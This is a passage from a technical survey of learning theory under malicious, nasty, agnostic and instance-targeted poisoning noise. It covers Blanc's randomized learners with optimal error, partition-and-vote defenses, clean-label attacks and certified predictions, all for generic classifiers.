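In the poisoned coin problem, "agnostic" refers to a benchmark. Each prediction is scored against the actual toss, so for a coin with p = 0.6, predicting heads has error 0.4, which is OPT. If the coin were instead described as the target rule "always heads" with 40 percent label noise, predicting heads would count as error zero. The coin's own randomness is part of the clean distribution and does not count toward the adversary's budget.

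Nasty noise can be added on top of a distribution for which no rule is perfect, and the analysis of ERM barely changes. Altering a fraction η of the sample changes the measured error of any rule by at most η. On the altered sample, the best rule therefore has an error of at most about OPT + η, and the rule that ERM picks does at least as well there. On clean data the chosen rule can be worse by another η, for a total of

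OPT + 2η,

apart from sampling error. This is the loss of 2η that majority vote suffers on the coin when the adversary does not know the target toss.

### Adversaries who see the sample

Agnostic noise and nasty classification noise differ only in when the adversary acts. With agnostic noise, the adversary is oblivious because it fixes the function g before the sample is drawn. With nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample before acting, and Blanc and Valiant call such an adversary adaptive. Malicious noise lies between the two because its adversary knows the examples generated so far but not the later ones.

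The adversaries in this section's attacks on ERM don't need to see the sample. The malicious adversary always submits the same example, and the nasty adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to flip each label at b. But the guarantees for ERM hold even against an adversary who has seen everything. So letting the adversary see the sample doesn't change the best error a deterministic rule can achieve.

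Blanc and Valiant asked whether the same is true for every algorithm and statistical task, not only ERM. They describe a type of corruption by assigning a cost to changing one example into another, and require the average cost to be at most 1. For nasty noise, every change has cost 1/η. For label noise, changing a label has cost 1/η and changing the point has infinite cost. An adaptive adversary changes the drawn sample within this limit, while an oblivious one changes the distribution. Other cost functions describe adversaries that can only delete examples or only add them.

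Their theorem on random subsampling, already applied to the coin, covers all of these types. For any test of the output, the highest probability of passing that the adversary can bring about differs by at most ε between the original algorithm under oblivious attack and the subsampled version under adaptive attack. For an algorithm that uses n examples, it is enough to draw them from a larger sample of order

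n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴,

where k is the largest number of values that a single example can take after corruption. For binary labels k is 2, so the size of the domain does not matter.

This cannot be proved in the natural way, by showing that an oblivious adversary can imitate any adaptive one, because that is false even for a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, η is one half, and the algorithm looks at two tosses from a large sample. An adaptive adversary can flip every toss that landed on the less common side, making the whole sample heads or tails. The two tosses then always agree, and are equally likely to be both heads or both tails. An oblivious adversary must choose a single new bias p′, and no p′ produces this distribution.

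Setting p′ to 0 or 1 with equal probability does produce it. Blanc and Valiant proved that a random choice among oblivious attacks can always imitate an adaptive attack on a subsample. Their proof conditions on a small random part of the altered sample. A few further examples drawn at random are then nearly independent, and their common distribution is, on average, close to one that an oblivious adversary is allowed to choose. The success rate of a random mixture of attacks is the average of the individual attacks' success rates, so at least one fixed oblivious attack does as well as the mixture.

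The theorem's sample bound is very large. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, n⁴/ε⁴ is 10¹², so the theorem is more useful for knowing what is possible than for choosing a sample size. But Blanc and Valiant showed that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. Their example is estimating how many values a distribution takes, given that it is uniform on an unknown subset of M values. If the adversary is oblivious and can only delete examples, roughly √M examples are enough, because repeated values start to appear at about that size and the learner can estimate the number of values from their frequency. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats. If the distribution takes all M values, a sample of n contains at most about n²/(2M) repeated pairs, so an adversary who can delete ηn examples can remove them all until n reaches 2ηM. The learner therefore needs a number of examples roughly proportional to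 M. On infinite domains the equivalence can fail altogether. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result in which finitely many examples are enough against an oblivious adversary who adds examples, but no finite number is enough against an adaptive one.

The theorem compares adversaries who can make the same type of change and differ only in what they know about the sample. It implies that agnostic noise is equivalent to nasty classification noise, and that malicious noise is equivalent to an oblivious adversary who mixes a fraction η of arbitrary examples into the data. Malicious and nasty noise remain different because an adversary who can only add examples is weaker than one who can also remove them. At η = 0.1, the lowest error a deterministic learner can achieve is 0.111 under malicious noise and 0.2 under nasty noise.

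## What random predictions gain against untargeted noise

The deterministic bounds for malicious and nasty noise come from a disputed point b, where a deterministic rule must always predict the same label. A learner that instead predicts each label at b with probability one half is wrong there only half the time. At η = 0.1, this lowers the error from 0.111 to 0.056 under malicious noise and from 0.2 to 0.1 under nasty noise.

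No other probability does better, because the errors under the two possible targets always add up to the whole weight of b. Under malicious noise, even a randomized learner therefore cannot guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η). In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved this lower bound in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* and asked whether a learner could reach it for every class with a sample of reasonable size, a question that remained open until 2026.

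### Knowing where to guess

When only one point is disputed, the learner knows where to guess. In general, the learner must work out which points are disputed and how strongly to favor one label at each.

On a small domain it can do this by counting. Suppose a point appears u times with label 1 and v times with label 0. If the target labels it 1, the adversary must have supplied the v examples, and the other u may all be clean. A learner that predicts 1 with probability q makes u(1 − q) expected errors on those u examples. To stay within the lower bound, it should make at most v/2 errors there, half the number of bad examples that the adversary spent on the point. If the target labels the point 0, the same reasoning requires vq to be at most u/2. Together these conditions give

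1 − v/(2u) ≤ q ≤ u/(2v).

Some q always satisfies both conditions, because (u − v)² is never negative. With an even split, q must be 1/2, while with a two-to-one split it can be anything from 3/4 to 1. Over all points, the learner makes at most ηn/2 expected errors on the (1 − η)n clean examples, so its expected error rate on them is at most half of η/(1 − η).

Counting works only if every point appears many times, but a man's exact height and weight may appear once in a sample or not at all. If a point appears once, the conditions reduce to repeating its label, and if it never appears, they don't determine a prediction. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached the optimal error by combining a similar way of memorizing labels with a probabilistic construction, but they needed a sample larger than the domain. With a sample linear in the VC dimension d, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of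 η/(1 − η), or 0.095 at η = 0.1. That learner must also solve a hard combinatorial problem, and it does not appear to run efficiently even with a fast subroutine for ERM.

### The optimal errors

Blanc closed the gap in April 2026 and also found the optimal errors for nasty and agnostic noise. The following table compares them with the deterministic optima. All errors are measured against the target rule. The sample sizes are for getting within ε of the random optimum and leave out constants and logarithms.

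| Noise | Deterministic optimum | At η = 0.1 | Random optimum | At η = 0.1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 0.111 | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.056 | d/ε² |
| Nasty, distribution unknown | 2η | 0.200 | 3η/2 | 0.150 | d/ε² |
| Nasty, distribution known | 2η | 0.200 | η | 0.100 | d/ε² |
| Agnostic or nasty classification | 2η | 0.200 | η | 0.100 | d/ε⁴ |

Random predictions halve the error in three of the four rows. In the fourth, where the noise is nasty and the distribution is unknown, they reduce it by only a quarter. This surprised Blanc, since the earlier upper and lower bounds were 2η and η.

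A learner needs much less data if a slightly worse factor is acceptable. Under malicious noise, about d/ε examples are enough for an error within ε of 0.51 · η/(1 − η).

### A learner for malicious noise

Blanc's proof replaces counts of repeated labels with votes of rules in the class. It begins with a loss that compares a random hypothesis h with one candidate target c. Up to a constant factor, each training example contributes to the loss as follows:

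- if c agrees with the example's label, the contribution is the probability that h mispredicts the label;
- if c disagrees with the label, the contribution is −1/2.

The loss is the average contribution. If it is at most zero, h's expected number of errors on the examples c labels correctly is at most half the number of examples c gets wrong. When c is the true target, it labels every clean example correctly and gets only the adversary's examples wrong, of which there are at most about ηn. The hypothesis therefore makes at most ηn/2 expected errors on about (1 − η)n clean examples, which is the optimal rate.

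The learner doesn't know the target, so it needs one hypothesis whose loss is at most zero against every rule in the class. Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that one exists. In the corresponding game, one player chooses a hypothesis and an opponent chooses a rule c, with the loss as the opponent's gain. Because the loss is linear in both choices, the order of play doesn't matter if both players may randomize. So it is enough to find a good hypothesis after the opponent announces a probability distribution μ over the rules.

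That is much easier. For a point x, let s be the share of rules, weighted by μ, that label x with 1, and let q again be the probability that the hypothesis predicts 1. If the training label is 1, the average contribution is s(1 − q) − (1 − s)/2. If it is 0, the average contribution is (1 − s)q − s/2. Neither is positive as long as

1 − (1 − s)/(2s) ≤ q ≤ s/(2(1 − s)).

These are the conditions from the small domain, with s and 1 − s in place of u and v. Here, however, the rules vote on every point, including those outside the sample.

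Two natural hypotheses break the conditions. If 60 percent of the votes are for 1, q must lie between 0.667 and 0.75. Following one rule drawn from μ gives 0.6, which is too low, and following the majority of all the votes gives 1, which is too high. Blanc's hypothesis lies between these. With probability 16/19 it follows the majority of seven rules drawn independently from μ, and with probability 3/19 it follows a single draw.

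| Share of votes for 1 | Allowed probability of predicting 1 | Blanc's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 to 0.750 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.833 to 1 | 0.901 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 to 1 | 0.982 |

The number seven comes from the behavior near an even split, where the two limits on q touch and both rise twice as fast as s. The hypothesis must therefore rise at that rate too. A majority of five draws is too slow, rising 1.875 times as fast as s. A majority of seven rises 2.19 times as fast, and the single draws bring that rate down to exactly 2.

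Using only seven rules at a time also keeps the sample small. The argument so far bounds the error on the clean part of the sample, but the goal is low error on fresh examples. Majorities of seven rules form a class whose VC dimension is at most a constant times d, so with a sample of order d/ε², the error on the clean examples is close to the true error for all such majorities at once.

To find the hypothesis without trying every mixture, Blanc assumes an ERM oracle, a subroutine that takes any dataset and returns the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on it.

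1. Start with μ concentrated on an arbitrary rule.
2. Form the hypothesis from μ, as above.
3. Find the rule c against which this hypothesis has the greatest loss. This is the rule that best fits the training labels when each label has weight 1/2 plus the probability that the hypothesis mispredicts it, so one call to the oracle on a reweighted sample finds it.
4. If the loss is at most ε, stop and return the hypothesis. Otherwise shift some of μ's weight to c and go back to step 2.

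The new rule receives two thirds of the weight in the first round, half in the second, two fifths in the third, and so on. The search stops after on the order of 1/ε rounds. Blanc proved this by showing that the procedure is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimizing convex functions. ChatGPT-5 had suggested the connection. The result is slightly stronger than the minimax theorem, which guarantees only a mixture of hypotheses built from different distributions μ, because the search ends with a single μ that works.

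### Nasty noise and an unknown distribution

The same learner has an error of about 3η/2 under nasty noise. It makes at most ηn/2 expected errors on the examples that survive the attack, as before, and may be wrong on all ηn examples that the adversary removed. This agrees with Blanc and colleagues' conversion from malicious to nasty noise, which turns an error of τ into about τ(1 − η) + η.

A learner that does not know the distribution cannot reduce the total to η by also guessing on the removed examples. Blanc proved this by hiding one heavily attacked point among many untouched ones.

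In one example, η is 0.1, the class shatters 1,003 points and the sample has 10,000 examples. The target's label at each point is an independent fair coin toss. In the clean distribution, point r has probability 9.92 percent, point w has 10 percent, and each of the other 1,001 points has 0.08 percent. The learner may know which point is r, but w is chosen at random from the rest. The adversary replaces all of the roughly 1,000 examples of w, turning 992 into examples of r and 8 into examples of w, all with the wrong label.

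| Point | Clean examples | Examples after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| r | 992 | 992 right, 992 wrong |
| w | 1,000 | 8 wrong |
| Each of the other 1,001 | 8 | 8 right |

The labels at r are evenly split, so the learner can do no better than guess, which adds about 0.05 to its error. The point w now looks exactly like the 1,001 untouched points because it appears about eight times, always with the same label. A learner that follows those labels is wrong at w, which adds another 0.1. The total error is 0.1496, and it approaches 0.15 as the number of shattered points grows.

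Trusting the labels less would not help. Guessing at all 1,002 of these points would remove 0.05 of error at w but add about 0.4 at the others. Guessing at them helps only when η exceeds 1/3, and then 3η/2 is already above one half, the error a learner gets by guessing everywhere.

Blanc and colleagues had left open whether random predictions could reduce their conversion's added error from η to η/2. The lower bound also shows that they cannot. Such a conversion, applied to the optimal malicious-noise learner, would give an error of η for nasty noise, which the hidden point rules out.

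### What knowing the distribution changes

A learner that knew the clean distribution would identify w because it appears only 8 times instead of the expected 1,000 or so. It could then predict randomly at both r and w, giving an error of just under 0.1.

To turn this into a learner for every class, Blanc estimates, for each candidate target c, how much of the sample the adversary must have replaced if c is the truth. Labels that disagree with c are one kind of evidence, and regions that are too common in the sample are another. For any region F of the domain, the estimate combines them as

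P[c(x) ≠ y or x in F] − P[x in F],

where the first probability refers to the altered sample and the second to the clean distribution. If c labelled a clean sample, no label would disagree and the two terms would be equal, apart from sampling error. Replacing one example changes the first term by at most 1/n. The difference is therefore at most the fraction that the adversary replaced, whichever region the learner tries, provided the regions come from a sufficiently simple family. (Blanc also allows points to belong to F with some probability.)

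Disagreements alone would not be enough. Suppose the adversary replaces every example of a point of weight 0.1 with a correctly labelled example of some other point. Two candidates that differ only at the missing point both fit the sample perfectly, but no prediction at that point is right for both. If F contains every point except the missing one, the estimate is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for both candidates. Guessing randomly at the missing point gives an error of 0.05 against each, well within the 0.1 allowed.

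The learner returns a hypothesis whose error against each candidate is at most the estimate for that candidate, plus ε. The estimate for the true target is at most about η, so the error against the target is also at most about η. A second minimax argument shows that such a hypothesis always exists, in the form of a mixture of majority votes over on the order of 1/ε² rules. No learner can guarantee an error below η, because an adversary can still make the labels at a point of weight 2η look like coin tosses.

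The learner doesn't need a full description of the distribution, only a sample of unlabelled points that the adversary has not corrupted. This sample has to be larger than the labelled one, on the order of d/ε⁴ points. Learners usually use unlabelled data because it is easier to get than labelled data, but here it also reduces the lowest error that anyone can guarantee, from 3η/2 to η.

Blanc gave no efficient way to search for this hypothesis, even with an ERM oracle, and listed efficient search as an open problem. Klivans and colleagues solved it in September 2026 with an algorithm that makes a polynomial number of calls to the oracle.

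### Label noise and multiaccuracy

When the adversary can alter only labels, the learner sees the true distribution of points in the training sample itself. It does not need a separate clean sample to reach error η, and disagreements are the only evidence of corruption that it has to consider. It is enough to find a hypothesis h such that, for every rule c in the class,

P[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ P[y ≠ c(x)] + ε.

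The true target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels, so the error of h against the target is at most η + ε.

Research on algorithmic fairness already had a name for this condition, multiaccuracy. If the labels are −1 and 1 and h̄(x) is the average prediction at x, a hypothesis h is multiaccurate when the average E[c(x)(y − h̄(x))] is at most a small number τ for every c in the class. The probability that h and c differ is (1 − E[c(x)h̄(x)])/2, and the probability that y and c differ is (1 − E[c(x)y])/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives E[c(x)(y − h̄(x))]/2, so the two conditions are identical with τ = 2ε.

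In the fairness setting, the functions c mark groups of people, and the condition keeps the average prediction for each sizeable group close to the group's average label. By Blanc's equivalence, existing methods for multiaccuracy also give learners with optimal error under agnostic noise. The malicious-noise learner can start from a multiaccurate predictor that is also calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, but this takes more data than the direct search.

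### Where the gain stops

ERM achieves the deterministic optimum for malicious, nasty and agnostic noise, and it always returns a rule from the class. With random predictions, a single algorithm no longer achieves the optimum for all three types of noise, and the learner no longer always returns a rule from the class.

Mixing rules from the class is not enough to reach the optimum. Consider ten points and the ten rules that each answer 1 at exactly one of them, a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose every training label is 0 and the ten points are equally common. Any mixture of these rules gives at least one rule a probability of at most 0.1. Let that rule be the target, and let the clean distribution be uniform over the nine points where it answers 0. Malicious noise at rate 0.1 produces this sample by submitting the remaining point with label 0. The mixture then has an error of at least 0.1,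 nearly twice the optimal 0.056. The majority of three different rules, which is not in the class, answers 0 everywhere and makes no errors on this clean distribution. Majorities are therefore needed to improve on mixtures here, not just to simplify the proof.

No single learner is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise, either. Suppose a sample of 1,000 has 700 undisputed examples of a point a, 200 examples of a point b labelled 1, and 100 examples of b labelled 0.

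- Malicious noise at rate 0.1 produces this sample if the target labels b with 1. The clean weight of b is then 2/9, and an error of 0.056 requires predicting 1 with probability at least 3/4.
- Agnostic noise at rate 0.2 produces it if the target labels b with 0. The clean weight of b is then 0.3, and an error of 0.2 requires predicting 1 with probability at most 2/3.

No probability meets both requirements. Someone who does not know which kind of noise to expect can still use the malicious-noise learner. Its error of 3η/2 under nasty noise also holds for weaker adversaries who alter only labels, and it has a lower error than the best deterministic learner in all of these models.

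The learner needs randomness only when some single points have high probability. Otherwise, it can toss a coin once for each point and keep the result, which gives a deterministic rule. Some points get the wrong label, but over many low-probability points the total error stays close to that of the random predictions. Blanc proved that if no point has probability above p, fixing the coin tosses changes the error by at most a constant times √(p ln(1/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For p of one in a million and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.0017. The deterministic bounds of η/(1 − η) and 2η are therefore much too high for data in which exact repeats are rare.

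Blanc adds that a practical learner could memorize the labels of heavy points. That works when most of the labels at such a point are right, but not at b, where the adversary has split them evenly. A coin is the extreme case, a single point with probability 1, so fixing the guess in advance would produce another deterministic learner.

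## Adversaries who know the test example

Learning theorists call an attack instance-targeted poisoning when a nasty adversary also knows the test example, as in the coin problem. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* traces the idea to *Can machine learning be secure?*, a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody turned it into a formal model of learning in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021).

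Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with the data a bank uses to train its approval rule. The applicant cares about one decision, not the bank's overall error rate. The general game has the same rules as the coin game, with a training sample S and a test example (x, y) in place of the tosses. The error under attack is the probability that some altered sample S′ within the budget makes the learner predict the wrong label for x.

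An untargeted adversary must choose one altered sample, and the rule learned from it is used on every test example. A targeted adversary can alter the sample differently for each test example. Gao and colleagues point out that the error under targeted attack is a property of the learner, not of any single rule, because the learner returns a new rule for each attack.

### Prediction stability

A learner can fail under attack because it was wrong anyway or because the adversary changed its prediction. Hanneke and colleagues separate the two. They measure prediction stability by the probability, over S and x, that some S′ within the budget changes the prediction at x, whether or not the original prediction was right. Call this probability the instability. Then

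error under attack ≤ clean error + instability.

The proof uses the fact that if an attack succeeds, either the prediction from the clean sample was already wrong, or it was right and the attack changed it. The probability of the first case is the clean error, so the probability that an attack succeeds is at most the clean error plus the probability that the attack changes the prediction.

The error under attack is also at least as large as each term alone. It is at least the clean error because the adversary can leave the sample unchanged. And if the adversary can change the prediction at x, one of the two predictions is wrong, and the adversary can choose that one.

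In the earlier example with 10,000 tosses and η = 0.05, majority vote has an instability of almost 1 on a fair coin and almost 0 on a coin with p = 0.6. A rule that always predicts heads has an instability of 0 on every coin, but its clean error can be as high as 1.

The instability of a randomized learner is the average of the largest change that the adversary can make to its probability of predicting 1. The learner that copies a random toss has instability at most η, so poisoning can increase its error by at most η.

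### Budgets that vanish as the sample grows

Gao and colleagues proved that a learnable class stays learnable under targeted poisoning if b/n goes to zero as n grows, where b is the number of the n training examples that the adversary may alter. They gave two methods.

The simpler method trains the original learner on a random subsample of √(n/b) of the n examples, where b is the number the adversary may alter. The subsample contains an altered example with probability at most √(b/n). If n is 100 million and the adversary may alter √n = 10,000 examples, the learner uses only 100 examples, and all of them are genuine with probability at least 99 percent. This method returns a rule from the class if the original learner did, but like the learner that copies a random toss, it needs private randomness.

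The other method cuts the whole sample into √(bn) blocks, trains one rule on each, and predicts by majority vote. In the same case, this gives a million blocks of 100 examples, and the adversary can alter at most 10,000 blocks, or 1 percent. The method needs no randomness as long as the altered examples stay in their original positions. If the adversary can also reorder the sample, Gao and colleagues assign examples to blocks with a random hash function, so that moving an example does not change its block.

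In later papers, Chornomaz and colleagues say these results cover both the realizable and agnostic settings, while Hanneke and colleagues say they cover only the realizable setting. The second description matches the original paper, where the definition of learnability assumes that the class contains a perfect rule. A remark defines an agnostic version, but the paper has no theorem about it.

The subsampling argument also works in the agnostic setting, because a clean subsample of k examples leaves an excess error of order √(d/k) whether or not a perfect rule exists. The voting argument fails there because it needs most blocks to be right on most test examples. When the label is a fair coin flip, the blocks split about evenly, and a few altered ones can decide the vote.

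### A fixed fraction and the limits of accurate learners

Gao and colleagues also showed what goes wrong when η stays fixed. Their example uses halfspaces, rules that label points 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, with the plane required to pass through the origin. The points lie on two circles, one directly above the origin and one directly below it. The target labels the upper circle 1 and the lower circle 0.

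Suppose the test point lies on the upper circle. The adversary picks a short arc around it that has probability mass η/3, and flips every label on that arc and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. This changes about 2ηn/3 labels. A slightly tilted plane through the origin fits the new labels perfectly, so the altered sample looks exactly like a clean sample for a different halfspace.

Any learner that can learn halfspaces from clean data must find that tilted plane once the sample is large enough. The learner then mislabels nearly the whole arc, usually including the test point. The adversary places the arc at random around the test point so that the learner can't make an exception for the middle. The error under attack approaches 1 for every fixed η, however small.

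This result applies only to learners whose clean error goes to zero on every halfspace, so it does not rule out a useful guarantee for other learners at a fixed η. Gao and colleagues showed that a learner that gives up some accuracy on clean data must still have error at least of order η, but they left open how low that error could be.

### Partition and vote

Hanneke and colleagues answered this question for the realizable setting. The optimal error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, and a deterministic learner achieves it. Like Gao and colleagues' second method, theirs trains rules on separate blocks and takes a vote, but the size of a block depends only on η:

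1. Cut the sample into about 7ηn consecutive blocks, each with about 1/(7η) examples.
2. Train one rule on each block.
3. Predict the label that most of the rules give.

Step 2 uses the 1994 one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Its expected error after k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), which is at most 7ηd for blocks of this size.

On the clean sample, at most a fraction 7ηd of the rules are wrong at the test point on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of them are wrong is at most six times this average, or 42ηd. The adversary then alters ηn examples. Each change affects one block, so the adversary reaches about a seventh of the blocks, and at most a sixth after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the rules were wrong before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority is still right. The error under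 attack is therefore at most 42ηd.

When n = 100,000, η = 0.0001 and d = 10, the adversary may alter 10 examples, and the learner trains 70 rules on about 1,429 examples each. Each rule has an error of at most 0.7 percent, so on average at most 0.49 of the 70 are wrong at the test point. The bound is 42 × 0.0001 × 10, or 4.2 percent.

Counting votes directly gives a better bound. The adversary controls at most 10 votes, and a wrong majority needs at least 35, so at least 25 rules must have been wrong before the attack. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.49/25, or 2.0 percent. Using 40 larger blocks lowers the bound to 1.6 percent. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant.

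Without an adversary, the same algorithm trained on all 100,000 examples has an error of at most 0.01 percent. Protection against ten altered examples raises the guaranteed error to between 1.6 and 4.2 percent, depending on the analysis. More data would not lower this error if η stayed the same. With ten million examples, the learner has 7,000 blocks instead of 70, but the blocks are no larger, and the adversary can corrupt 1,000 of them instead of ten.

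The small blocks also protect this learner from the attack on the two circles. The two flipped arcs have a total probability of 2η/3, so a block of 1/(7η) examples contains on average only 0.095 examples from them. More than 90 percent of the blocks contain none, so their rules are unaffected. But if the tilted plane were the true target, the learner would usually miss the arc too, however much data it had. A learner that resists a budget of η has to ignore patterns much rarer than η, including real ones.

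### Why the error grows with the VC dimension

Given enough data, ERM has an error of about 2η against an untargeted adversary for every class of finite VC dimension. The factor d appears only when the adversary knows the test example. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this factor is then unavoidable. Their proof uses points so rare that the adversary can relabel every copy of any one of them.

Suppose the class shatters d points, d − 1 of which have probability η/2 each, while the last has all the remaining probability. A fair coin toss decides each point's label. A rare point appears about ηn/2 times in the sample, which is within the adversary's budget. If the test point is rare, the adversary can therefore label all of its copies 0 or all of them 1, whatever the true label is. If the learner follows these labels, the adversary can make it wrong every time. No strategy does better than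 ignoring them and guessing, which is wrong half the time, because the other points carry no information about this one.

In the example above, there are nine rare points of probability 0.00005, each appearing about five times in the sample. The adversary can make ten changes, which is enough to relabel any one of the nine points in almost every sample. Without knowing the test point, the adversary could relabel only about two of them. For a learner that follows the labels, the targeted attack causes about four and a half times as much error, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of rare points.

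Hanneke and colleagues' general lower bound is the smaller of ηd/32 and 1 percent. It holds even for learners that use private randomness. At η = 0.0001 and d = 10, it is 0.003 percent, more than a thousand times below the upper bound of 4.2 percent. The calculation with nine rare points gives 0.022 percent. So the rate dη is known only up to a large constant. This matters in practice because at η = 1 percent and d = 10, the upper bound 42ηd is 4.2, which is uninformative since an error can't exceed 1.

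### Stability certificates

A vote also shows how secure a prediction is. Each altered example can change only one rule, so the adversary has to alter at least as many examples as there are votes to overturn. If a votes favor the prediction and c oppose it, the prediction survives any

(a − c)/2 − 1

changes to the sample. Hanneke and colleagues call this number, divided by n, a certificate. A 68-to-2 vote, for example, has a certificate for 32 changes. The exact number of changes that a prediction can survive may be impossible to compute, since it requires checking every possible altered sample, but counting votes is easy.

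The learner can compute the certificate from the sample it receives, even if that sample is poisoned. If the certificate covers 10 changes and the adversary made no more than 10, training on the clean sample would have given the same prediction. With 70 rules, a certificate covering 10 changes requires at least 46 votes for the prediction. In the worked example, at least 96.7 percent of test examples get both the right prediction and such a certificate, whatever the adversary does.

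### Returning a rule from the class

Partition and vote is improper, because a majority of halfspaces is usually not a halfspace. To get a proper learner, Hanneke and colleagues look for a single halfspace that agrees with the vote wherever the vote is lopsided. They rely on a known result that, for any finite collection of halfspaces from a class of VC dimension d, some halfspace agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/d of the collection disagree with it.

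The vote must now be nearly unanimous, which makes the bound worse in three ways. The learner needs about 5dηn blocks so that the adversary reaches only a small share of them. The blocks are smaller by a factor of order d, so each rule has an error of up to 5d²η. The proof must also use Markov's inequality to rule out a dissenting share of 1/(4d) instead of a sixth, which multiplies the error by 4d. The resulting bound is 20d³η. The learner finds the rule for each block with a support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the separating plane farthest from the examples.

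At η = 0.0001 and d = 10, this bound is 2, so it gives no guarantee. The lower bound grows only linearly in d, and Hanneke and colleagues left open the correct power of d for proper learners.

Much better guarantees are possible when the points are spread evenly. Gao and colleagues studied points distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions, again with planes through the origin. Any plane ERM chooses disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction of about 2η of the sphere, so the angle between the two planes is at most about 2πη. Only test points within that angle of the true boundary are vulnerable, and they make up at most a fraction of about 5√d·η of the sphere.

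| Learner | Assumptions | Bound | At η = 0.0001, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | any class, realizable | 42dη | 4.2% |
| Proper variant | halfspaces, realizable | 20d³η | none |
| ERM | halfspaces, uniform on a sphere, large sample | 5√d·η | 0.16% |

The factor √d reflects the geometry of high dimensions, not just the method of analysis. Most of a sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√d of any plane through its center, so tilting the boundary slightly can move it past most points. Gao and colleagues showed that once η is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, then on almost every test point the adversary can defeat any proper learner that learns halfspaces from clean data.

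### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a learner could simply treat the errors of the best rule as additional poisoning. The corrupted fraction is then about OPT + η, and partition and vote has an error of order d(OPT + η). Hanneke and colleagues remove the factor d from the first term by training the blocks with an agnostic version of the one-inclusion graph algorithm. Its error after k clean examples is at most C(OPT + d/k) for some constant C. The vote then has an error under attack of at most

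6C·OPT + 42C·dη.

The factor of 6 again comes from Markov's inequality. If each rule is wrong with probability OPT, a sixth of them could be wrong at the same time with probability 6·OPT, and the bound allows for this.

This guarantee is useful when OPT is small. If OPT is 1 percent in the worked example, the bound is 10.2 percent times C. When OPT is a sixth or more, the first term alone is at least 1, since C is at least 1. For nearly fair coins, OPT is far above a sixth. A better analysis could lower the constant, but no deterministic learner can reduce it to 1, as the next section proves with the coin.

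### Poison with correct labels

So far the adversary could put any label on any point. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an adversary that can only add correctly labelled examples, but as many as it likes. They worked in the realizable setting because it is otherwise unclear what a correct label is, as with a coin, where neither heads nor tails is correct.

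Adding correct examples can't raise the overall error of ERM much, but it can make ERM mislabel a particular test point. Suppose the class consists of intervals between 0 and 1, and the target labels every point 0. One version of ERM returns the longest interval that contains no example labelled 0. After 99 uniformly random examples, that interval covers about 5 percent of the points on average, and this is the clean error. But an adversary who knows the test point can add correct examples to all the other gaps until the gap around the test point is the longest. This works for every test point outside the sample, so the error under attack is 100 percent.

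A version of ERM that returns the shortest interval containing the positive examples is immune to this attack, as is the learner that returned the smallest rectangle around the men of medium build. More correct examples can only enlarge that rectangle within the true one, which removes errors without adding any. Blum and colleagues prove the same for every class in which the overlap of two rules is also a rule, and they give robust learners for all classes of VC dimension 1.

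Linear classifiers can't be learned under this attack in two or more dimensions. The proof is easiest to picture on a sphere, where the target labels a circular cap 1 and everything else 0, and all the training examples lie on the edge of the cap. Given a test point on that edge, the adversary chooses a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the test point, and adds examples from it, correctly labelled 0. The training set now contains examples from two touching circles, one labelled 1 and the other 0, and either circle could be the edge of the true cap. The test point's label depends on which circle is the true edge, so the learner is wrong half the time, however large the sample.

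This is consistent with the bound of 42dη because here the adversary adds as many examples as the original sample contained. Blum and colleagues show that if the adversary can add at most t examples, about dt/ε training examples are enough for error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that some classes need this many. With t = ηn, the error is again about dη. Their learner also votes over blocks. It works just as well when the added examples have wrong labels, so requiring the adversary to use correct labels does not improve the worst-case rate when its budget is limited.

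Adding even a single correctly labeled example can undermine a standard method. Blum and colleagues construct a distribution in which the two classes are clearly separated, but an SVM needs a number of training examples exponential in the dimension to resist one added point.

### Predictions certified as correct

A stability certificate guarantees that the adversary did not change a prediction, but the prediction may be wrong even without an attack. For example, a learner that always answers 0 could certify every prediction against any budget. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* introduces a stronger certificate that guarantees the prediction is correct as long as the target belongs to the class and the adversary stayed within a stated budget.

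The learner considers all rules in the class that make at most ηn errors on the sample it received. The target must be one of them, because it errs only on altered examples. If all these rules agree at the test point, the learner outputs their common label, which must be correct. If they disagree, the learner abstains. The adversary can therefore make the learner abstain but can't make it certify a wrong label.

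The learner can find the certificate with two calls to ERM. It first adds many copies of the test point labelled 0, which forces ERM to return a rule that predicts 0 there, and counts that rule's errors on the original examples. It then does the same with label 1. Suppose the sample has 1,000 examples, the best rule that predicts 1 on the test point makes 4 errors, and the best rule that predicts 0 makes 61. Then label 1 must be correct unless the adversary altered more than 60 examples.

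No learner can certify more points than this one. Suppose some rule disagrees with the target at the test point and on at most 2ηn of the training examples. The adversary can relabel half of those examples, which leaves a sample within ηn changes of a clean sample for either rule. Both labels at the test point remain possible, so no certificate can be valid. A learner can therefore certify a point against every attack exactly when all rules within distance 2η of the target on the clean sample agree at that point.

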